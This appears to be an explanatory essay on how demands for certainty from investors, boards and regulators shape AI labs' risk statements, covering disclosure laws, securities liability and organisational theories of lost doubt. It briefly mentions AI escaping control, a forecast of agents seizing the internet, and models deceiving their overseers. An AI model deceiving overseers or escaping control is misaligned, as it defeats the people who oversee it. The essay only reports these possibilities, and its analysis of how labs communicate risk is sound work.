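# How Demands for Certainty from Investors, Boards and Regulators Shape What AI Labs Say About Risk

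## Who asks AI labs for certainty, and where the labs answer

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also publish statements about how dangerous the models are and how fast the labs expect them to improve. Investors, company boards and regulators base decisions on those statements, although the science behind them is young. Researchers still disagree about how to test a model for a dangerous ability and how far a test result applies to real use. Labs may therefore sound surer than their evidence warrants, and one possible reason is that the people they answer to want firm answers.

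### The audiences and their decisions

Investors decide what to pay for shares. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the market-data company PitchBook, set out what Anthropic's filing would have to show "to justify $965 billion". Investors can price a share without certainty from the lab, for example by discounting it for a stated one-in-ten chance of disaster, but this is much harder when the lab admits it does not know the chance.

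Boards approve strategy and, in some companies, the release of models. OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024, which has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had used this power. Anthropic gives its board a smaller part in routine risk decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's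 models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Regulators can permit what AI labs do, inspect it or punish it. California, New York and the European Union have laws on the most advanced models, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the sale of shares. It is easy to read too much into the SEC's clearance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

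All of these audiences depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most publicly acknowledge no AI risks at all, so outsiders cannot tell which of the silent companies manage their risks well. It also notes that companies that do disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism. An audience can therefore push a company to stay silent as well as to sound confident.

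Nobody, including independent auditors, can yet give an investor or a regulator the degree of certainty that an audited set of accounts provides. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

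### The documents in which labs answer

A *system card*, also called a model card, is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, known failures and safeguards. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) traces the form to a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that developers state a model's intended use, its performance across groups and its known limitations. Labs have since extended the cards to cover more serious dangers, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing such results: they build public trust by providing evidence for safety claims, and they let third parties scrutinise the methods. The company issues the card under its own name, and readers include customers, researchers and regulators.

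A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe. Most of the commitments depend on *thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which the lab must add safeguards or make a new decision. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. These arrangements may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version in August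 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The document uses the single term "systemic" risk for what the two bodies of law define separately. It keeps the company's older framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company can therefore describe the same practices in two documents, for readers with different powers over it.

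A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a lab argues for an overall judgement of the catastrophic risk from its models, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. The report must assess each threat and the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, so the lab has to reach a conclusion even when the evidence is thin. Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public receives a redacted version.

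Before selling shares to the public, a company files a *prospectus* with the SEC on Form S-1. US law requires the chief executive, the chief financial officer and a majority of the directors to sign it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus also lists lawyers from two outside firms. A prospectus includes *risk factors*, which warn investors of things that could harm the company. In Anthropic's, they take up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

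Executives also write essays and give interviews. These reach the same investors, but they have no fixed format, and no securities form dictates their contents. When Anthropic (2026) announced the price of its shares that November, it stated that it was making the offering "only by means of a prospectus", but a buyer would also have heard years of remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. For example, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

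### Safety judgements and capability timelines

These documents contain two kinds of claim. A *safety judgement* is about an existing model, for example that the risk is low or that the model has not crossed a threshold. A *capability timeline* forecasts when AI will be able to do a specified thing. Ortutay reports one from September 2026, when Amodei warned that in six to 12 months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet.

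A forecast with a date can be publicly proved wrong when the date passes, but a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely almost never is, even when it is badly wrong. Suppose a lab puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is 1 in 100. The probability of a year without catastrophe is 99%, compared with 99.99% if the lab were right, so a quiet year gives an observer almost no help in choosing between the two figures. Anyone checking a safety judgement therefore has to look at the reasoning and tests behind it.

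A safety judgement can include a forecast. For example, Anthropic will treat its threshold for models that automate AI research as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes "or expects" a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

### Ways of being too sure

One way labs respond to demands for certainty is to give a yes-or-no verdict on ambiguous evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In the same note it wrote that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published these doubts with the verdict, but a reader who sees only the verdict will miss them. OpenAI explained less when it described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so still below its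 threshold. A critic pointed out in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that OpenAI's model o3 had done well on one of four biology tests and had matched or beaten the expert baseline on the others. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion from those scores, or what result would have changed it.

*Overprecision* means giving a narrower range or a more exact probability than one's knowledge justifies. A researcher who privately thinks a capability could arrive at any time in the next ten years but tells a reporter "two to three years" is being overprecise, even if the capability arrives in month 30. Amodei's window of six to 12 months is narrow, but whether it is too narrow depends on what he knew. The word "could" also makes his forecast hard to score, because a year without such a swarm would not show that AI was incapable of leading one.

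A lab that doesn't disclose what it did not test can mislead readers as much as one that publishes a false number. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that labs often fail to draw out a model's full ability during testing, which makes the model look weaker than it is, and that they publish too little for outsiders to tell how large the error is. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that developers rarely update their documentation after a major change to a model. A statement that was accurate at release can therefore become too confident.

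Labs sometimes admit gaps in their testing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It also said there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's ability as a result, but a reader would want to check that claim.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Suppose a lab makes ten claims, each with 95% confidence, and seven of them hold. A well-calibrated speaker would expect nine or ten to hold. If each claim really had a 95% chance of being true, and the claims were independent of each other, the chance of seven or fewer holding would be

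1 − 0.599 − 0.315 − 0.075 ≈ 0.012,

where the three subtracted figures are the chances of exactly ten, nine and eight holding. Bad luck on that scale comes about once in 87 such sets. Overconfidence is the likelier explanation.

A single failed claim is much weaker evidence. A well-calibrated speaker who is 95% sure will be wrong one time in 20, and will have at least one failure in ten such claims about 40% of the time. An observer might start out believing that one lab in ten is overconfident, with "95%" claims that hold only 70% of the time, and that the rest are well calibrated. One failure is six times as likely from an overconfident lab (30% against 5%). By Bayes' rule, that failure should raise the probability the observer gives to this lab being overconfident from 10% to 40%, but the lab is still more likely to be well calibrated.

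Critics also tend to remember the failures, so a fair count needs every claim of the same kind, including the unremarkable ones that held. Claims that share an assumption will fail together if that assumption is wrong, so ten of them may provide little more information than one. In practice, the worst obstacle is vague wording, because nobody can score a claim that a risk is "low" without first deciding what number "low" meant.

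### What could explain confident claims

The causal question is whether the same lab, holding the same evidence, would have expressed more doubt to an audience that did not press for a firm answer. Brundage and colleagues give reason to suspect some pressure. They describe a structural conflict of interest in labs that judge their own models, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off prematurely to meet release dates. But a deadline is not quite the same as a demand for certainty, and at least four other factors could produce confident statements or hide them.

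Labs may believe what they say. Models are hard to measure, and Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate deception. Its example is PaLM, a Google model that now looks worse for most uses than an earlier OpenAI model, though anyone who trusted the press release would have concluded otherwise.

Confident claims may also be sales talk. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic published claims about a model it had not released to build hype before its share sale. On this view, even warnings of danger can serve as advertising, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one.

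Founders' optimism would make AI labs confident even if nobody asked them for certainty. People who doubt that AI will advance quickly, or that a careful company can manage it, seldom start an AI lab. Anthropic's founders also keep control after the listing. According to the Anthropic filing, one special share gives their holding company 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

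Legal caution works in the opposite direction, since a company that fears lawsuits lists everything that might go wrong. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Quantinuum's total shows that the special dangers of AI can't explain all of the length. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

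Nolan thought the filing contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever seen from a company going public, while the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same text as "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Impressions of tone will not settle which explanation is right, but the explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Where to look |
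|---|---|---|
| Demand from institutions | Surer wording for audiences that ask for a verdict; doubts that vanish between draft and publication | Experiments on advisers and audiences; testimony from insiders |
| Sincere belief | The same confidence in private as in public | Internal messages; statements to staff |
| Sales talk | Overstatement in whichever direction raises the price, peaking before launches and share sales | Timing of claims; comparison across audiences |
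| Founders' optimism | Confidence that is older than the investors and regulators | Early essays; records of past forecasts |
| Legal caution | The most hedging where a company can most easily be sued | Legal texts; studies of many filings |

No single kind of evidence is enough. A record of forecasts can show that a lab is overconfident, but not why. Comparing what one company tells different audiences gives better evidence of the cause, but the audiences differ in their legal powers as well as in what they want to hear. Differences between companies may help a little. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By September it had ruled out a listing that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), while Anthropic went ahead. If public investors were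 the main source of pressure, the two companies' statements should have drifted apart that autumn. But both had private investors to satisfy throughout, so even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the listing alone.

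## What the law requires labs to say about risk

The rules that applied to AI labs in December 2026 contain few demands for certainty, so they give little support to the idea that regulators push labs to sound certain. California requires labs to describe their methods and summarise their results. The European Union comes closest to demanding a verdict on risk, but it also asks labs to explain their doubts about that verdict. US securities law protects companies that attach warnings to their predictions.

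| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a lab must supply | What can bring a penalty or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Description of method, summary of results | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk; breaking its own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | The same, with higher fines for repeat violations |
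| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Verdict, risk estimate, description of method, account of uncertainty | Breaches of the AI Act; misleading answers to the European Commission |
| US securities law on prospectuses | In force | Risk factors, with no set verdict or number | Material misstatements and misleading omissions |

### California and New York

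California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording covers overstating risk as well as understating it, so a lab that exaggerated a model's danger to impress customers could also break the law.

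The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that tested its model carefully but wrongly concluded that it was harmless would probably not violate the ban. If the lab had barely tested the model, its statement would probably be unreasonable, even if it sincerely believed the model was harmless.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The statute sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material, so a lab that writes "we found no catastrophic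 risk" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain all of this. The law doesn't require developers to give a probability, state a level of confidence or list what the tests could have missed.

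California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which can turn a company's promise into a legal duty to reach a conclusion. For example, OpenAI's promise about models at its "High" threshold obliges it to decide whether a model has reached that threshold. OpenAI chose the threshold, and California only enforces the promise. This gives labs a reason to write vaguer thresholds. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may discourage labs from weakening their frameworks in obvious ways.

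The penalties are small. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers can be fined. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in that class. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, more than 10^26 operations, not by what it can do. A lab that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the rules.

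A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't stay entirely silent, because they must publish the summaries. But the objection is reasonable for voluntary statements, such as interviews, essays and candid remarks about what worries the staff.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban and exception as SB 53 and rules out private lawsuits. The legislature lists the effective date as January 1, 2027, so the law was not yet binding in December 2026.

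Before the amendment, the ban applied only to documents that developers wrote to comply with the act, and only if they misled readers "knowingly", according to the National Law Review. The amended ban drops "knowingly" and covers statements made anywhere, so an honest but careless claim can now break it. But lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

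### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the accompanying Code of Practice as voluntary but the default way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A grace period for enforcement ended on August 2, 2026, according to the compliance site GPAI Safeguards. Article 101 of the act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

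The safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. A company that signs it commits to identifying a model's systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding, yes or no, whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process. It may put the model on the market only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also explains how to reach the answer. The company defines measurable tiers of risk by what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm, for which the Code accepts a score such as "moderate" instead of a number. It then applies a *safety margin*, an allowance for ways the assessment could be wrong.

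Suppose a company sets a tier at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its new model scores 52%. If outside testers got ten points more out of the company's earlier models than its own staff did, the company should allow for a true score of 62% and treat the tier as reached. Under the Code, the margin should account for this failure to draw out a model's full ability, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that follows the text closely would therefore have to check its own calibration.

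Before releasing a model, the company must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In it, the company must justify the verdict in detail, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain uncertainties about how people will use the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months.

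The Code also requires a company to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. None of the American rules requires anything comparable.

Companies give the AI Office their frameworks and reports essentially unredacted, but they publish only summaries, and only as necessary. A company can therefore include a doubt in the full report and omit it from the public summary without breaching its duty to tell the regulator.

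The Code does reward certainty in one place. Under its recitals, companies should use state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. A company that claims to have conclusively ruled out a risk can therefore avoid expensive testing.

### Liability for a prospectus

US securities law looks at risk from the viewpoint of investors who lost money. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* calls this standard stricter than the one for companies that register under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover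 up to the full offering price. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

Interviews and system cards are not part of the registration statement, so investors who sue over them usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule. Under that rule, investors have to prove that the speaker intended to mislead or was reckless.

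In 1995 Congress added a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements, a protection against private lawsuits over predictions that fail. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can qualify in two main ways. It can label the prediction as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it fail. Without that label and warning, it is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false or misleading, so the protection also covers a sincere but reckless forecast.

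A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit must consider the company's cautionary language, so the company may win before its opponents see any internal emails. The section also creates no duty to update a forecast. If a company predicts a breakthrough within two years and privately loses faith in that prediction after six months, this provision doesn't require it to say so.

The definition covers financial projections, management's plans for products and the assumptions underlying them, so not every capability timeline would qualify. "We plan to release an automated researcher by 2028" fits, but "AI will surpass human scientists by 2028" fits only if the company uses it as an assumption behind a plan or projection.

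The safe harbour also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and it protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Anthropic therefore had no statutory protection for the predictions in its prospectus. Once public, it can claim that protection for later forecasts. The SEC can lift the exclusion by rule.

Judges have partly filled the gap with a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which sufficient warnings can stop a prediction from being misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that public and private companies can use it, although the standard varies between federal appeals courts. A company going public has more reason to write long warnings because it can't rely on the statute.

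In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He said regulators had once expected two or three pages, but legal teams now advise listing every generic hazard to gain legal protection. Atkins wants to cut disclosure, which gives him a reason to stress the waste, but the length of Quantinuum's risk factors fits his account. The SEC has since proposed letting some companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). It had not adopted the proposal as of late October.

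A federal appeals court held in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has already occurred. A lab might face the same complaint if it warned that its models "could" deceive their overseers when it had already caught one doing so.

Securities law also restricts what a company may say outside its prospectus while it is going public. Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026) reports that Atkins called these restrictions a "spider web". The restrictions give a lab a reason to keep quiet elsewhere in the months when investors are paying the most attention.

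### When "we believe" misleads

A safety judgement is usually an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court set out when an opinion in a registration statement can create liability. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong.

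As an invented example, a lab's prospectus might say, "We believe catastrophic risk is low." Under this rule, buyers could win by showing that the company did not believe it. If they found messages in which executives put the yearly risk at 5%, the company could reply that it considers 5% low. That would be hard to disprove because the sentence in the prospectus contains no number. Amodei's public estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity wouldn't settle such a case either, because it concerns AI in general, not one company's current models.

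The statement would be easier to challenge if it included a reason. If the lab wrote that it believed the risk was low "because our models failed every test of biological weapons knowledge", and one model had passed, the reason would be false even if the lab sincerely believed the risk was low.

Even the short sentence could mislead by omission. An investor would assume that the company had investigated as carefully as so serious a claim warrants. If it had never tested whether its models could escape control, or if its evaluators had told management that the tests supported no conclusion, the sentence would mislead investors about its basis. But the company need not report every disagreement. Kagan gave the example of a junior lawyer who doubts a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. By analogy, omitting one researcher's worries would probably not make the sentence misleading,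 but omitting those of the head of evaluations might.

Under the ruling, companies can also avoid liability by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear "the real tentativeness" of the belief. A lab would be safer in court if it wrote that it believes the risk is low, but that its tests cannot exclude certain dangers and some of its evaluators disagree, than if it wrote only that the risk is low. *Omnicare* does not punish sincere overconfidence, though, so a lab that tested seriously but misread the results would face little chance of liability for declaring the risk low.

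### What regulators have enforced

The SEC's cases over exaggerated AI claims have involved simpler falsehoods. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had overstated how far its drive-through system could take orders without human help. That April it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were completing by hand.

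In each case an investigator could check the claim against an existing product. Investigators can't check "the risk is low" or a forecast about 2028 that way, so these cases should deter labs from claiming capabilities their products lack much more than from overstating their confidence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. The investigation began in the summer, and the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*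 (2026). A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that anyone lied. Still, the FTC has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Applied to safety claims, that standard would require labs to have stronger evidence for more confident claims.

The White House has meanwhile asked for outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before the standards are due. These deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on September 29.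 An auditor could confirm that a lab followed its procedures without being able to confirm that the risk is low.

### Where the law rewards doubt

The American laws offer little support for the claim that regulators demand certainty. Securities law rewards hedging, and a false statement in a prospectus could cost a company billions of dollars after a large offering, while California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. SpaceX's prospectus named the Californian, New York and European laws as risks to its AI unit xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), but a cautious lawyer would list them even if the threat were minor.

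Legal hedging is a poor substitute for calibrated estimates of risk. The safe harbour lets a company make a confident forecast as long as it includes warnings. The company gains no legal protection by attaching a probability to each warning, since that gives a plaintiff a specific number to dispute. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning of "existential risk to humanity", but a reader can't tell from those words whether the company thinks the chance is 20% or 0.02%.

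It is less clear how courts would treat written doubts after an AI disaster. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough records of risk management reduce a developer's liability, because American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats had one. Their evidence that records help comes from other industries and includes research on nuclear security with judges, lawyers and insurers. But a plaintiff could use recorded doubts to show that a lab knew of the danger and went ahead.

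The European Code is the best case for the claim because admitting more doubt widens the safety margin, and a wider margin can keep a model off the market. The yes-or-no decision to release doesn't itself require certainty, since a lab can release a model while admitting a 5% chance that its assessment is wrong. In the example above, a company that admits its tests may be ten points too low has reached the tier at 60%, while one that admits to only five points says the true score could be as high as 57% and can proceed. Admitting the same doubt in a prospectus would reduce the company's legal exposure without delaying the release.

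A lab that responded only to these incentives would therefore sound more certain in its European Model Reports than in its prospectus. Outsiders can't easily check whether labs do this, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets only summaries.

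## Why an organisation may state more certainty than it has

If American law mostly rewards expressing doubt, overconfident statements from AI labs need another explanation. Social scientists had developed several possible ones before labs wrote system cards. All of them allow an organisation to sound more certain than its evidence warrants without anyone lying, but they differ on where the doubt gets left out.

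### Doubt lost inside the organisation

In *Organizations* (1993; first published in 1958), March and Simon described a process they called *uncertainty absorption*, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't see how weak the evidence was, so they have to trust the conclusion or redo the work.

Suppose a lab tests whether its new model helps novices plan a biological weapons attack. It recruits 24 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless stand-in task. Twelve use the model, and three of them produce a workable plan. The other 12 have only a search engine, and two of them succeed.

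| Writer | What they write | Doubt they drop |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Three of 12 succeeded with the model and two of 12 without it. The groups are too small to exclude a large effect, the model refused questions that a determined user could have got answered, and the graders disagreed about four plans. | None |
| Team lead | A small trial found no statistically significant difference. | The refusals and the graders' disagreement |
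| Executive | Testing found no significant help for novices, so the model is below our threshold. | The size of the trial |
| Author of the public summary | The model does not meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. | That the finding came from one trial of a stand-in task |

Each writer has a good reason to shorten the findings. The team lead has to fit 30 results on two pages, and the executive has to decide whether to release the model. The last step misleads most because it turns "we found no difference" into "there is no difference". By the usual rough formula for a 95% interval, three successes with the model and two without it, in groups of 12, are compatible with anything from the model lowering the success rate by 24 percentage points to raising it by 41.

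Nobody outside the lab demanded certainty in this example. Even without such a demand, some doubt would disappear because busy people summarise. A board that insists on a yes or no would probably make the loss worse, since a one-word answer can't include the sample size.

Uncertainty absorption should affect alarming results as much as reassuring ones. If eight novices had succeeded with the model, the public summary might state that the model helps people build biological weapons, again without mentioning the stand-in task. A lab that only wanted to reassure people would instead drop the doubts about good news and keep every doubt about bad news ("this was one small trial"). Comparing how often summaries keep the doubts about each kind of result would therefore help to distinguish ordinary summarising from spin.

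The organisational theorist Karl Weick first studied the book in 1959 and reread it in 2017. In *Evolving Reactions*, Weick (2019) reported liking it more the second time and called it a durable set of foundations. However, the book's account of uncertainty absorption gives no rate at which doubt disappears, so it can't be used to predict how much doubt will be lost in a lab with four layers of review. Layers of review can also restore doubt. For example, some of the Anthropic employees who receive the company's full risk reports could notice a missing caveat and ask for it to be put back.

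### Incredible certitude

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, puts more of the blame on the people who ask for advice. "Incredible certitude" is his name for certainty that nobody has good reason to believe. He starts from the point that conclusions come from data plus assumptions. With the same data, stronger assumptions produce stronger but less credible conclusions.

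In the novice trial, five of the 24 people succeeded. To conclude from this result that the model is safe to release, the lab must assume that its volunteers resemble real attackers and that the stand-in task is about as hard as the real one, and the conclusion is less credible if either assumption is doubtful.

Manski sorts false certainty into six types. The versions for AI labs in the table are invented.

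| Type | What happens | What it could look like at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true although it may be wrong | Every lab treats the same benchmark as the measure of danger |
| Duelling certitudes | Experts reach contradictory conclusions from different assumptions, and none admits doubt | Two labs announce incompatible dates for the same capability |
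| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to the desired conclusion | Staff choose a test because they expect the model to pass it |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst applies a finding to a different situation without good grounds | A one-day trial stands in for a year of determined effort |
| Illogical certitude | The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence | "No significant difference" becomes "no difference" |
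| Media overreach | The public hears of an analysis too early or in exaggerated form | A headline announces that a model is safe on the basis of one test |

Manski's main example of wishful extrapolation is drug approval. Patients volunteer for trials, so they may differ from the patients who later take the drug. The longest trials typically run two or three years, which is often too short to observe the outcome that matters, so researchers may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. AI evaluators have a harder version of this problem, because they can't ethically run the real experiment even briefly.

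His best evidence that demand matters comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In a 25-page letter in March 2010, it predicted that a health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no range for that figure. For the following decade, it gave only a "broad range", between a quarter and a half of one percent of national income. Congress uses the ten-year figure in its formal budget process, but under its rules it asked only for some information about later decades.

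Doctors and insurers could change their behaviour soon after the law passed, so Manski sees no reason for the uncertainty to begin only in year 11. After talking to CBO staff, he was confident that the director knew the $138 billion figure was a rough estimate at best. The director still felt bound by established practice. In Manski's reading, the law that created the CBO doesn't forbid it from publishing a range.

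This comes close to the comparison one would want for an AI lab, because the same organisation, writing about the same law in the same letter, gave a precise figure only where its audience required one. The comparison is imperfect because the second decade is harder to forecast. That could justify a wider range for later years, but not the absence of any range for the first ten. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, estimated that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion, and he also gave no range.

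Manski tells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. "Ranges are for cattle," Johnson replied. "Give me a number." The econometrician Jerry Hausman similarly told Manski at a 1988 conference that "the client needs a point".

Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, examined the reasons people give for supplying a point estimate. Some economists believe that their clients cannot cope with doubt, but Manski found little support for this in psychology. Clinicians recognise an intolerance of uncertainty, but they link it to an anxiety disorder that affects roughly 3% to 7% of people at some time in their lives. Most people give sensible probabilities when asked for them in surveys.

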